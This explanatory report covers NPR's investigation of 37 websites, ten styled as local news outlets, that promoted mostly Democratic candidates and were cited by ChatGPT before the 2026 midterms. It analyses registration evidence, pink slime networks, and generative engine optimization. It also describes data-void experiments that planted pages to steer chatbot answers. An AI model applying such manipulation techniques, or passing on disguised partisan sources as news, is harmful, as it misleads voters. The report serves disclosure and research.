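# NPR's investigation of 37 websites that promoted mostly Democratic candidates and were cited by ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms

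## What did NPR report about the 37 websites?

On October 30, 2026, four days before the US midterm elections, the American public broadcaster NPR reported on a network of 37 websites that promoted mostly Democratic candidates. NPR reported that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was citing sites from the network in its answers about competitive races for the House of Representatives. Ten of the sites looked like local news outlets, and NPR could not find out who ran them. Huo Jingnan wrote the article, titled "Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates".

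This account of NPR's findings is second-hand. It relies on *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), a summary that the website Bot Mutiny published the day after NPR's article. *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats* (Smith, 2026), a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, agrees with the summary on the main example and that the operator is unidentified. Smith also worked from NPR's article, so the agreement suggests that Bot Mutiny read the article correctly on these points but adds no new evidence for NPR's findings.

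In the main example, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District care about affordability. ChatGPT listed Sean McCann, the Democrat, first, credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. According to Smith, the Beacon was one of several sources for the answer. The site described itself as covering Kalamazoo, southwest Michigan and the lakeshore communities. Its source code, which browsers and search engines read but visitors rarely see, labeled its articles as news articles. NPR found 16 stories on the site, all about McCann, his policy positions and his record as a state legislator.

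Bot Mutiny's summary mentions no false statement in those 16 stories, and McCann's plan may well have been the most detailed one available. NPR objected to the presentation. A voter reading the answer saw a link to what seemed to be a Kalamazoo newspaper, and had to open the site and look around to learn that it covered only one politician.

Nine other sites in the network also looked like local news outlets, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive House race. Each of the ten candidates was also the sole subject of a second site, which published opinion articles urging people to vote for them. These second sites are probably all among the 37, in which case the pairs account for 20 of them. The network also promoted candidates for other federal, state and local offices, again mostly Democrats, and some candidates for nonpartisan posts such as judgeships. NPR noted that most of the 37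 sites were openly partisan and linked to sources such as congressional voting records. The phrase "pretending to be local news" in NPR's headline therefore describes the ten sites that looked like news outlets much better than the rest.

### Who did what, and when

VisionHeight, a digital security firm, identified the 37 sites as a group and wrote a report on them. It gathered data on when the sites were created, studied their publishing patterns and checked their Google rankings. NPR reviewed the sites' content, asked chatbots questions it had written about the races, and tried to reach whoever registered and ran the sites, who may or may not have also paid for them. NPR's reporting also included candidates, Democratic organizations, the technology companies and several outside specialists. One specialist, Andreas Sjöstedt of the forensics firm Erebus, was not involved in VisionHeight's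 research and gathered his own registration data.

VisionHeight concluded that the 37 sites belong together, largely from registration evidence. NPR found that ChatGPT cited them, but it counted a response whenever it linked to an article from the network, so its count depends on VisionHeight's list. If VisionHeight grouped a site wrongly, NPR's total could change. The Kalamazoo Beacon example would still hold, because anyone who opened the site could see what it published.

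All of the sites date from September 15, seven weeks before Election Day on November 3. Articles went up in batches during September and October, and their volume led VisionHeight to suggest that the operator may have used AI to help write them. NPR ran its questions on October 22 and 23, when the sites were a little over five weeks old, and ChatGPT cited the network in about half of its responses. NPR published its report a week later, four days before Election Day.

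### How ChatGPT finds and cites web pages

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text. Training stops at some date, so the model alone has no information about websites created later. A site as new as the Kalamazoo Beacon could appear in a chatbot's answer only through web search.

According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, so a voter can get an answer based on web pages without asking for a search. ChatGPT usually rewrites the question into one or more short queries and sends them to outside search providers. In OpenAI's example, a researcher's question about the latest cancer drugs aimed at a protein called CCR8 becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After processing the first results, ChatGPT may send narrower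 queries. It then uses the pages it found to write an answer with linked citations.

ChatGPT also estimates the user's location from their device's internet address and may add it to the query. A request for restaurants "near me" then becomes a search for restaurants in San Francisco. If a voter in Kalamazoo asked about "my" House race, ChatGPT might include the name of the city or region in its search, and a site with Kalamazoo in its title would be a natural match.

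Nobody outside OpenAI knows which searches ChatGPT ran for NPR's question, but they presumably named the district and the issue. Pages that discuss one House candidate's affordability policy at length are probably scarce, and here someone had recently written a set of them. ChatGPT's answer ranked McCann by the detail of his *published* plan, and such a ranking depends on which pages the search returns. It tends to favor the candidate who has been written about most, whatever the other candidates think about affordability.

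OpenAI describes only in general terms how ChatGPT chooses among pages. A site's owner has to allow OAI-SearchBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect web pages. ChatGPT then ranks results by "multiple factors" meant to favor relevant and reliable information, and the company doesn't guarantee any site a place. OpenAI warns that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong. It advises users to open the cited source, check its date and whether it supports the answer, and prefer an authoritative source when accuracy matters.

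Most of that advice would have helped very little with the Beacon. A voter who followed the link would have found a recent article, laid out as local news, that supported what ChatGPT had written. Only the last point, about authoritative sources, is relevant to the problem, and following it requires voters to recognize for themselves that a newspaper they have never heard of is not a real one.

### Pink slime sites

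American journalists call this kind of outlet a pink slime site, meaning a partisan or paid-for website that presents itself as ordinary local news. *Investigating local partisan shadow news* (2020), a Columbia Journalism Review interview with the researcher Priyanjana Bengani, explains that the term compares the outlets' hidden agendas to the cheap additives in processed meat. Bengani had begun studying such networks about a year before the interview, well before chatbots could search the web.

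In June 2024, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 1,265 pink slime outlets in the United States, compared with 1,213 daily newspapers. The total passed the number of newspapers after NewsGuard's analysts found a pro-Russian network of 167 sites, 64 of which imitated local outlets. The category therefore includes foreign propaganda as well as domestic campaigning. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) found that 45% of the sites targeted communities in swing states. Michigan, where Kalamazoo is located, was among the states they targeted most often.

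Some publishers reject the label "pink slime." Tara McGowan, who founded the left-leaning network Courier, complained after the 2022 midterms that "old guard media elites" were lumping her outlets in with real pink slime operations. CJR later wrote that whether a given network meets a particular definition is arguably beside the point. It is easier to decide whether the label fits the ten local-news-style sites than it was for Courier, because McGowan defended her network under her own name and nobody had done so for the Beacon at the time of NPR's report.

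Ten more sites hardly change a count of 1,265, and Patrick Warren of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub told NPR that disguised advertising has a long history. But the material reached voters in a new way. An ordinary pink slime site has to attract readers, whereas ChatGPT could pass on the gist of the Beacon's material to voters who never visited the site, citing the Beacon as a source.

### How many voters asked chatbots about the election

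The best figure for how many people use chatbots to find information about the elections comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults, conducted from October 12 to 18, 2026, days before NPR's tests. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% were doing so. Pew treated this as a low number, and it is a small share of adults, but it amounts to around 20 million people.

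Of the 427 respondents who used chatbots for election information, 76% had looked for candidates' positions on issues, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the same survey. NPR asked ChatGPT this kind of question about Michigan. In the same group, 71% had used a chatbot to check something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% had asked for suggestions on how to choose a candidate. The margin of error for these shares is 5.7 percentage points. Among adults under 50, 11% used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those 50 and over.

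A larger figure, 42%, also circulated that autumn. It is the share of all US adults who search for information with chatbots, according to Pew's table of responses (Pew Research Center, 2026). A photo caption in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a separate NPR story from November 2, wrongly gives it as the share of chatbot users, which is 86%. The 42% figure comes from a February survey and covers searches for information of any kind, so it is weak evidence of how many people use chatbots for elections. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the report on that survey, also found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT, far more than used any other chatbot, and that 13% got news from chatbots.

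Other polls asked different questions. In May, Change Research surveyed 1,892 people online and weighted the results to match registered voters. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. This is higher than Pew's count of people already doing so, which is unsurprising because respondents were describing their plans six months before the election. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), based on 1,000 adults, found that 56% never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics and that 63% were uncomfortable using one to help decide their vote.

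Some voters were comfortable asking chatbots for help with elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about the Los Angeles mayoral primary. She wanted links to well-regarded progressive groups and advice on voting strategically against the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude supplied voter guides and recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over City Council member Nithya Raman. *Some young Michigan voters are turning to AI for political research* (Javed and Speagle, 2026) reported in October that people in Michigan were also using AI to research candidates.

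An average congressional district has about 600,000 adults. If Pew's national figures held there, roughly 48,000 of them used a chatbot for election information, and about 36,000 asked about candidates' positions. Only some of those people used ChatGPT, and fewer still will have asked a question that led to one of the 37 sites, so fewer people, perhaps far fewer, saw a citation to one. But in a close race, even a small fraction of 36,000 could exceed the winning margin.

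## What ties the 37 websites to one operator?

The best evidence that the 37 sites share an operator is when they were registered. According to Bot Mutiny, registry and digital certificate data show that all of the sites date from September 15 and that all but one were registered within eight minutes of each other.

Thirty-six registrations in 480 seconds is about one every 13 seconds. Buying web addresses one at a time normally takes longer, because the buyer has to type each name, confirm that it is available and go through the checkout. The pace suggests a bulk order or a script, a short program that repeats a task automatically. Both are ordinary ways to buy web addresses, and many registrars, the companies that sell them, let customers paste in a list of names and pay for all of them together. Either way, the buyer had a list of names ready. Another site in the network was called the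 Wolverine State Report, after a nickname for Michigan. Names like this and Kalamazoo Beacon fit particular places, so the operator had probably picked at least some of the races before September 15.

Coincidence is not a plausible explanation for the timing. If unrelated people had registered the sites at random times that day, each site would have had a 1 in 180 chance of falling inside a particular eight-minute window, since eight minutes is 1/180 of a day. For two sites the chance would be 1 in 32,400, and for 36 it would be effectively zero, even allowing for people buying more addresses during working hours.

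The remaining site has a weaker tie to the others. It dates from the same day, but Bot Mutiny does not explain why its registration fell outside the window. The operator may have forgotten to buy the address and bought it later, or reused one bought earlier.

### What the records contain

Each web address ending, such as .com or .org, has a registry, the organization that keeps the master list of addresses with that ending. When a registrar sells a new address, the registry adds an entry that anyone can look up for free. The entry lists the registrar, the name servers (the computers that direct visitors to the site) and the time, usually to the second. The registry's own system records the time, so a buyer cannot backdate it. An operator who wants to hide the connection between several sites has to spread the purchases over days or weeks, and whoever bought these 36 addresses did not do so.

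A lookup covers one address at a time, so an investigator can use it to check a list of 37 sites but not to compile one. To find sites registered together, an investigator can compare a registry's full lists of addresses from two consecutive days and look up the new names. Many registries share these lists with researchers on request, and security companies sell databases that save customers the work.

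Investigators can also trace websites through their digital certificates. A certificate is a file that lets a site offer encrypted connections, and most browsers warn visitors about a site that lacks one. A company or nonprofit called a certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site's address. The major browsers also require certificates to be recorded in public logs, which nobody can edit afterwards. The logs exist so that the owner of an address can notice if someone else obtains a certificate for it, but they also give investigators a dated record of new websites.

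The registration shows when somebody bought an address, and the first certificate shows roughly when somebody set up a website there. Speculators buy addresses in bulk and resell them, so addresses bought together can end up with unrelated owners. That seems very unlikely here if the sites were set up on the day of the purchase. The certificate times otherwise add little to the registration times, because many hosting companies request a certificate automatically when a customer connects an address. Addresses that one customer buys and connects together therefore tend to get their certificates together too.

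A single certificate can also cover many web addresses. A certificate shared by several of the 37 sites would usually be stronger evidence of a common operator than timing, although some hosting companies have put unrelated customers on the same certificate. Bot Mutiny mentions no shared certificate.

Neither kind of record necessarily identifies the operator. Registrars collect their customers' names and contact details, but most have withheld individuals' details from public lookups since the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Customers can also use a privacy service, which lists its own contact details publicly instead of theirs. The registrar still has the customer's account and payment details. The registration time, registrar and name servers stay public, so an investigator can be fairly sure that one person registered two sites without knowing who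 that person is.

NPR could not find or reach the operator, so the public registration records for the 37 sites presumably contained no usable name. Earlier operators left more identifying information. Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* (2022) described at least 51 local-style sites whose registrations named a company, Local Report Inc. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) mentions others that disclosed their owner deep in their privacy policies.

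### VisionHeight's research and Sjöstedt's check

VisionHeight mostly investigates hacking. Its home page, *Intel that turns Dark Infra Into Autonomous Security Decisions*, advertises a system that links web addresses, certificates and IP addresses so that a company's security team can see a whole attack campaign at once. In one of the firm's published investigations, *Tracking GRIDTIDE*, Daniel (2026) started from a list of computers and web addresses that Google had connected to a suspected Chinese espionage group. By following activity on the listed computers, Daniel found three more that the group had used. Much of the evidence came from VisionHeight's private monitoring data, which outsiders cannot check. The evidence on the 37 sites is easier to check because anyone with the list can look up the registration times.

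VisionHeight may have started with one known site here too and used it to find the others. The available sources do not explain how it found the first site, and they do not include its report or its full list of sites.

This gap affects how strongly the eight-minute registration window suggests a single operator. The calculation about coincidence assumes that VisionHeight picked out the sites for some other reason, such as their content, and then discovered that the registration times matched. But it may have started with one site and searched for others registered at about the same time, in which case the times were bound to match. People register roughly 100,000 new .com addresses a day, or several hundred in any eight minutes, and nearly all of them are unrelated. Some will concern politics, especially before an election. *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber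 threats* (Landers, 2026) reports that Check Point, a security company, found a surge in election-related registrations this year and cautioned that registering an address does not by itself establish malicious activity.

If VisionHeight did search by time, the evidence for a common operator is how much the sites resemble each other. That evidence would still be strong, because several hundred unrelated registrations would be unlikely to include three dozen sites promoting candidates, mostly from one party. But a search by time would miss any site the operator registered on another day, so the network could be larger than 37.

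Sjöstedt, the outside specialist from Erebus, gathered certificate and registration data. A Stockholm company called Erebus, very probably the firm he co-founded, focuses on Russian and Chinese influence operations. Its *Hybrid Threat Intelligence* lists tracing registrations, mapping shared hosting and analyzing certificate logs among its methods, so reading these records is routine work for such a firm.

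Bot Mutiny attributes the September 15 date and the eight-minute window to both analysts' data. Sjöstedt's work makes it very unlikely that VisionHeight misread the times or got them from a faulty database. He and VisionHeight consulted the same kinds of public records, so his work does not add a new kind of evidence, such as a payment or account that the sites shared. It is unclear whether he looked for the sites himself or checked VisionHeight's list. If he only checked the list, he confirmed its dates but did not test whether any sites were missing.

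### Other features the sites share

All 37 sites had an llms.txt file, a plain-text file that lists a website's content for AI systems. Alisha Ukani, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that most websites do not have one. The files are therefore some evidence that the sites are connected, but weaker evidence than they might seem.

Unrelated sites use these files too. The Candidate, a reference site about federal elections that describes itself as neutral, has one, along with a longer companion file, The Candidate's *long-form LLM-discovery pointer*. A site's owner doesn't have to write the file, because *Website LLMs.txt*, an add-on for the publishing software WordPress, provides it automatically. If one WordPress installation runs many websites, the add-on gives each of them its own file, including websites created later. Whether the network uses WordPress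 is unknown, but the example shows that all 37 files could come from a single setting. That would fit one operator very well, but it would also fit several customers of the same web design agency.

The sites also explicitly allowed a long list of AI crawlers, and many of their articles were written as questions and answers. Anyone who wants chatbots to cite a website might make the same choices, so these features are better evidence of the sites' purpose than of who ran them. Small accidental details would be more useful for linking the sites. If all 37 listed the same crawlers in the same order, with the same spelling mistake, they would almost certainly have come from one template. Bot Mutiny does not describe the sites in that much detail.

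The pairing of a news-style site with an opinion site for each of ten House candidates is stronger evidence of a single operator. Ten campaigns working separately are unlikely to have all chosen this arrangement, especially on the same day.

Investigators of other networks have also relied on several features together. DomainTools' *Fifteen (Newsletters) On A Skateboard* summarizes research on a group of web addresses that imitate well-known Western news outlets. The operators registered the addresses in clear waves, favored cheap address endings, and repeated naming patterns, and DomainTools concluded that this was one managed and sustained operation. The eight-minute window is tighter than a wave of registrations, but that network had a longer history to study, including how its operators replaced addresses they lost.

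### Did AI write the articles?

VisionHeight suggested that the articles were written with AI because of how many went up in batches. This inference is much weaker than the one from the registrations, and the case for a single operator doesn't depend on it.

Posting in batches is common, since most publishing software lets an author prepare articles in advance and release them together, and new websites often launch with a stock of material. The volume is more suggestive, but the only article count in Bot Mutiny's summary is the Kalamazoo Beacon's 16 stories. If that were typical, the network would have held around 600 articles after six and a half weeks, or about 13 a day. One person would struggle to write that much, but four or five people could manage it by writing short pieces from candidates' websites and voting records, and so could one person with a chatbot. The chatbot is the likelier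 explanation in late 2026 because AI tools are cheap and widely used, but that judgment is based mainly on how people work now, with little evidence from the sites themselves.

Other investigations have turned up more direct evidence of automated writing:

- Researchers at DoubleVerify, a company that checks online advertising, studied more than 200 websites run by a single group. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reported that the group had left its instructions to the AI exposed in the sites' code.
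- 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* ran three articles by the Hanover Institute through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classified everything except the bibliographies as AI-written.
- Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* described records from the publishing system of a site called Acutus. The median time between the first and last corrections to a story was 44 seconds, and publication typically followed 10 seconds later. The site's own AI reviewer had marked 42 of 94 stories as needing revision, and all 42 appeared anyway.

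The exposed instructions are close to proof. Detection tools make mistakes, and three articles are a small sample, but they at least examine the writing itself. The Acutus records show that no person could have edited the stories carefully. Bot Mutiny's summary contains nothing comparable for the 37 sites. Running the Beacon's 16 stories through a detector would be an easy first test.

Even firm proof of AI writing would do little to connect the sites, since unrelated people use the same few chatbots. Posting times could be more useful. If batches of posts appeared on many of the sites within the same few minutes, that would suggest that one person or program was still running them weeks after the sites were registered. It is unclear from the summary whether this happened.

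### One operator, possibly several clients

The evidence makes it very likely that one person or organization set up the 37 sites, but this does not mean that one campaign group wanted them. A political group could have built the network for itself, or a marketing company or web agency could have built it for several clients. The registration records would look the same in both cases. An agency might well buy all its clients' web addresses in one order, put the sites on the same hosting and install the same software on each.

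A conservative network of local news sites has worked in roughly this way. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pink slime network gets $1.6M election boost from PACs* traced at least $1.6 million to the network from three political action committees, which raise money to influence elections. The network published articles boosting candidates the committees supported, and hosted websites on its infrastructure that one committee had paid for. An investigator could have linked those websites to the network from technical data alone, but would have needed the financial records to learn that it had several paying customers.

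In VisionHeight's espionage investigation, Daniel left out servers on Google's list that disguise their users' location when comparing detection dates, because several unrelated groups can use one such server. Unrelated websites can likewise share a hosting company, web agency or software template, which makes it harder to tie the 37 sites to one operator.

The choice of candidates offers a small clue about who ran the sites. The Wolverine State Report covered five candidates for city councils in Michigan, and a campaign committee for House candidates would have little reason to pay for those articles. The mixture of races would make more sense for a vendor with various clients, or for an activist group with a long list of people it wanted elected. The operator could also have been testing whether the technique worked. The registration data doesn't favor any of these three explanations over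 the others.

Technical links also cannot show what a client knew. In its report *Glass Onion*, Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns, examined web addresses that imitated English- and Chinese-language news outlets. Many of the sites used the same template. Chinese marketing firms placed promotional articles on them, and the likely clients then cited the articles as proof that influential outlets had covered them. Graphika could not tell whether the clients knew the outlets were fake.

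## How did the websites get into ChatGPT's answers, and how often?

NPR wrote 37 questions about the races and entered each one once into ChatGPT, Google's chatbot Gemini and Google search. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of 37 answers. Seventeen of these linked to a site styled as local news, and two linked to sites covering a whole state. Gemini cited none of the network's sites and declined to answer seven questions. None of the sites appeared on Google's first page of results or in AI Overview, the AI-written summary Google places above many results.

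The gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is too large to be due to chance. Even if all seven of Gemini's refusals were on questions where ChatGPT cited the network, Gemini answered at least 12 other such questions without citing it, and it never cited the network when ChatGPT did not. ChatGPT's citation rate is harder to estimate.

### How reliable is the 51% figure?

Nineteen out of 37 is 51%, but with so few questions, chance could change that figure considerably. If NPR had drawn its questions at random from everything voters might ask about these races, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 67%.

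But NPR's reporters wrote the questions themselves, presumably after seeing VisionHeight's list of sites, rather than drawing them at random. The one example in Bot Mutiny's summary is about a policy issue in a district where the network was promoting a candidate. Voters also ask chatbots where to vote or who is ahead in the polls, and a site like the Kalamazoo Beacon has no information on those subjects. The confidence interval does not account for error from the choice of questions. The network had local-news-style sites for only ten of the 435 House districts, so ChatGPT surely cited it in far fewer than 51% of all answers about House races.

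An older dispute shows how much such rates can vary between tests. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes two 2025 attempts to measure how often chatbots repeat false claims from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of websites. NewsGuard found that they did so about a third of the time. A study in the Misinformation Review put the rate at about 5% and found that the failures clustered in data voids, which are topics with little credible information. A tester who asks mainly about such topics will get a much higher rate than one who asks about a broad mix.

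NPR also noted that a chatbot's answers can differ significantly when someone repeats a question. Chen and Koudas (2026) measured this in *What Drives AI Citations?* by asking one of the models behind ChatGPT the same 651 questions about home internet service 13 times. The cited pages overlapped by only 15% between two runs on the same day.

ChatGPT cited the Beacon far more consistently than that. NPR later ran one query five times, and the Beacon was cited every time. A site that ChatGPT cited half the time would have only a 1 in 32 chance of appearing in all five answers. The contrast may come partly from the counting method, because Chen and Koudas compared individual pages, and ChatGPT could have linked to a different Beacon article each time. NPR also probably picked a query that had already led to the Beacon, so the five repeats are weak evidence about the other 36 questions. If the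 results for those questions were similarly consistent, with some nearly always leading to the network and others almost never, a second run of all 37 would have given a total close to 19.

The sources ChatGPT cites can also depend on who is asking, because it can store facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested how these memories affect answers about the 2026 midterms by giving six models identical search results and changing only the stored facts about the user. When the memory recorded a preference for a particular publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. Memories that described the user as a Republican, or as distrustful of mainstream media, moved the citations politically to the right. Hagar used research software instead of ChatGPT, so the size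 of the effect may differ there. Still, two Kalamazoo voters with different chat histories could have asked NPR's question and received different sources.

### The Wolverine State Report

Bot Mutiny's figures appear to contradict each other. ChatGPT reportedly cited the Wolverine State Report every time for the five Michigan city council candidates the site covered. Judging by its name, that is a state-level site, yet only two of the 19 answers cited state-level sites.

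There are at least three ways to reconcile the numbers:

- NPR asked about the council races separately from the 37 questions. This would fit Bot Mutiny's description of the test as being about competitive House races.
- NPR covered the five candidates in two questions, perhaps one for each of two cities.
- NPR asked five questions, one for each candidate, and counted the Wolverine State Report among the sites posing as local news.

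Bot Mutiny's summary does not show which explanation is right, but the overall result is similar under all three. Without the council races, ChatGPT cited the network for 51% of the questions under the first, 49% under the second and 44% under the third. All three figures are well inside the interval of 36% to 67%.

### Features aimed at chatbots

The sites' design follows the usual advice of generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of shaping web content so that chatbots retrieve, cite or repeat it. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) counts more than 50 companies worldwide that sell GEO as a service. The sites combined permissions for AI crawlers, question-and-answer articles and llms.txt files, so NPR's test could not separate the effects of the three. Research on other websites suggests that the crawler permissions and the llms.txt files had very little effect.

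A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may read. Crawlers can ignore the file, and any crawler it does not restrict may read everything. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) examined these files on 569 startups' websites in October 2026. It found that 82% named no AI crawler and that only three sites blocked a crawler used for AI search. The network's long list of permissions therefore gave AI crawlers roughly the same access that most of these startups gave them by default.

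Robots.txt seems to make no difference to ChatGPT-User, the crawler OpenAI uses to open a page when a user's question calls for it. OpenAI also uses OAI-SearchBot for search and GPTBot to collect training data. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put pages on their own servers, asked OpenAI's model about them and logged every request. ChatGPT-User fetched the pages without ever requesting robots.txt.

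The network might have benefited indirectly if real news outlets had blocked AI crawlers. HTTP Archive's *Generative AI*, an analysis of about 12.9 million websites, found that when popular sites name AI crawlers, they nearly always do so to block them. Mehri and colleagues cite research by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, who found that reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. If a Kalamazoo newspaper had blocked OpenAI's search crawler, the Beacon would have had one fewer competitor. It is unclear whether any newspaper in these districts did. Publishers can keep their articles out of training data by blocking GPTBot, without blocking the search crawler.

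The permissions are better evidence of what the operator wanted, although they did not take much effort, since anyone can copy a list of crawlers from a public catalog. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) combined several such catalogs into a list of 63 names. Miller found a similar openness in a Russian influence operation, where 98% of the web pages examined let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. That figure would be more informative next to the one for ordinary websites, which may well be high too.

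#### llms.txt

Most websites lack an llms.txt file, as Alisha Ukani told NPR. HTTP Archive found a valid one on about 2% of pages in July 2025. PPC Land's *llms.txt adoption rises 8.8x but 97% of files get zero AI requests* describes a survey of more than 3 million websites by the company Originality.ai. The number of files rose from 4,088 in June 2025 to 36,120 in May 2026, or about 1% of the sites surveyed.

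There is little sign that AI search tools read the files. Linehan's *We Analyzed 137K Sites* examined traffic records from 137,210 websites that use an analytics tool from Ahrefs, which sells software for improving search rankings. About 28% had an llms.txt file, a high share that Linehan attributes to Ahrefs' unusually technical customers. In May 2026, 97% of those files received no requests. Crawlers that find pages for AI search made 1.1% of all requests for the files, and OAI-SearchBot alone made 0.74%. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, fetched the files more often than any AI search crawler did.

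OpenAI's documentation on its crawlers does not mention llms.txt files, according to PPC Land. Google states in a revised help page, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*, that "Google Search itself doesn't use them." The network's operator may have believed the files would help, or may have used software that creates them automatically, but they are unlikely to explain ChatGPT's citations.

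#### Questions and answers

The question-and-answer articles could have helped the websites get cited, but probably more because of their content than their layout. Chen and Koudas followed ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for 90 days and compared pages with others on the same website. Popular websites get more citations for many reasons, so a comparison between websites can make a layout look effective just because popular websites happen to use it.

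Their results for blocks of frequently asked questions show the problem. Pages with such a block had 18% more citations when compared across websites, but 3% fewer when compared within a website, and the 3% difference is small enough to be chance. The blocks were more common on the websites that were cited most. Some earlier research had found page structure to be important. For example, *AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior An Empirical Analysis of the GEO16 Framework* (2025) calls structured features "a key determinant" of citation, but it covered Brave, Google and Perplexity, not ChatGPT.

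Pages were cited more often when they closely matched the questions people asked. A page whose best paragraph matched the questions one standard deviation better than other pages on its website received 15.5% more citations. For ChatGPT alone, the gain was 9.5%. A closely matching title made no difference for ChatGPT, probably because it rewrites the user's question before searching. A plain paragraph on where Sean McCann stands on affordability would match NPR's question well, whether it appeared in a question-and-answer article or an ordinary one.

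Another study, *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026), points to different features. It analyzed which pages ChatGPT retrieved and cited for 282 difficult research questions. The odds that ChatGPT would retrieve a page were about twice as high if the page contained statistics and a third higher if it credited outside sources in the text. Most of the network's sites linked to voting records, which might have helped them in the same way. However, Chen and Koudas found no effect from outbound links when they compared pages within the same website, which Guerra and colleagues did not do.

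### Why little competition probably mattered more

Together, the page features that Chen and Koudas measured explained only 2.8% of the differences in how often ChatGPT cited pages from the same website. How often ChatGPT's own search retrieved a page, and how high it ranked, explained 32%. For an average question, ChatGPT looked at 26 pages and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages that its search ranked first, compared with 3.5% of those ranked between 11th and 20th. All 22,315 pages it cited came from its search results. The study put commercial questions to a small model, so the exact percentages may not hold for elections, but a site that ChatGPT's search does not find cannot be cited, whatever its layout.

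A new site ranks high most easily when few other pages cover its subject. Guerra and colleagues tested this by inventing 56 false or meaningless claims on subjects with almost no coverage, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. For each claim, they published one web page and then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about it. The page turned up in 31% of the answers. The chatbots attached a warning to only about a quarter of the planted material that they cited or used.

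Search engines had to know about the pages first. Guerra and colleagues put 20 pages on an established website, submitted 21 on new websites to Google by hand, and left 15 on new websites for search engines to discover. The first two groups, 41 pages in total, had a success rate of 42.3%. If the researchers asked the same number of questions about every page, the other 15 almost never appeared. The network's operator may therefore have done something more useful than writing llms.txt files, such as submitting the sites to search engines. At least one of the sites was in Google's results by early October, about three weeks after it was registered.

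More has been written about a competitive House race than about an invented claim about red aircraft. Candidates have their own websites, and newspapers and reference sites cover them. But few pages are likely to cover one candidate's position on a single issue in detail. City council candidates usually get even less coverage, which would explain why ChatGPT cited the Wolverine State Report for all five. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of AI answers to voters' questions, found that the chatbots relied on Wikipedia more than on any other source for questions about candidates. This is another sign of thin sourcing, because Wikipedia seldom says much about a first-time candidate's policies.

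#### Did it help to look like a newspaper?

Each of the ten House candidates had both an opinion site and a local-news-style site, which allows a rough comparison. ChatGPT cited the news-style sites in 17 answers and, if Bot Mutiny's two categories account for every citation, never cited the opinion sites. All 37 sites had an llms.txt file, so if the opinion sites were among the 37, these files cannot explain the difference.

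ChatGPT may have cited the websites because they looked like news outlets. Evertune's *What AI Models Are Saying to Voters Ahead of the Midterms* found that about 86% of ChatGPT's sources for questions about the midterms were independent sites, especially news outlets, compared with 41% for questions of all kinds. Evertune, which sells data on how chatbots describe brands, suggested that AI companies had steered their models toward trusted sources for elections. If so, that steering would also have helped sites that passed for newspapers.

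But the articles also differed. The news-style sites described candidates' positions, while the opinion sites urged people to vote, and NPR's example question asked about a candidate's position. ChatGPT could have cited the Beacon over the opinion sites simply because it answered the question. Chen and Koudas also found that showing or hiding publishers' names barely changed how ChatGPT's model ranked products, which is some evidence that a name like Kalamazoo Beacon doesn't have a strong effect. A fair test would be to publish the same articles under a newspaper's name and a campaign's name, and count the citations for each.

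### How Google and OpenAI responded

Google did much better than OpenAI in NPR's test, which ran only on October 22 and 23. In early October, VisionHeight had found at least one of the sites on Google's first page of results, ranked above Ballotpedia, a widely used reference site on American elections. Google spokesperson Davis Thompson told NPR that the company had detected a policy violation "in this instance" and taken "swift action". Google may already have removed the site or pushed it down before NPR ran its test.

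Thompson's statement, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, does not name the policy. It may be the rule against what Google calls scaled content abuse. Google warns in its guide for website owners that creating separate content for every variation of a search breaks this rule if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. It is also unclear when Google acted and whether it acted against one site or all 37. If it acted only after NPR's test, something else must have kept the sites out of the results.

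If Google had acted against the sites in its search results, that would probably have affected Gemini and AI Overview too. Thompson said that Google's AI features are built on its search ranking systems, and according to Google's guide, a page must be in the search index to appear in those features. Removing a site from the index would have mattered more than lowering its ranking, because Gemini might still have found a lower-ranked site. Chen and Koudas found that 93% of the pages Gemini cited were outside Google's top 50 results.

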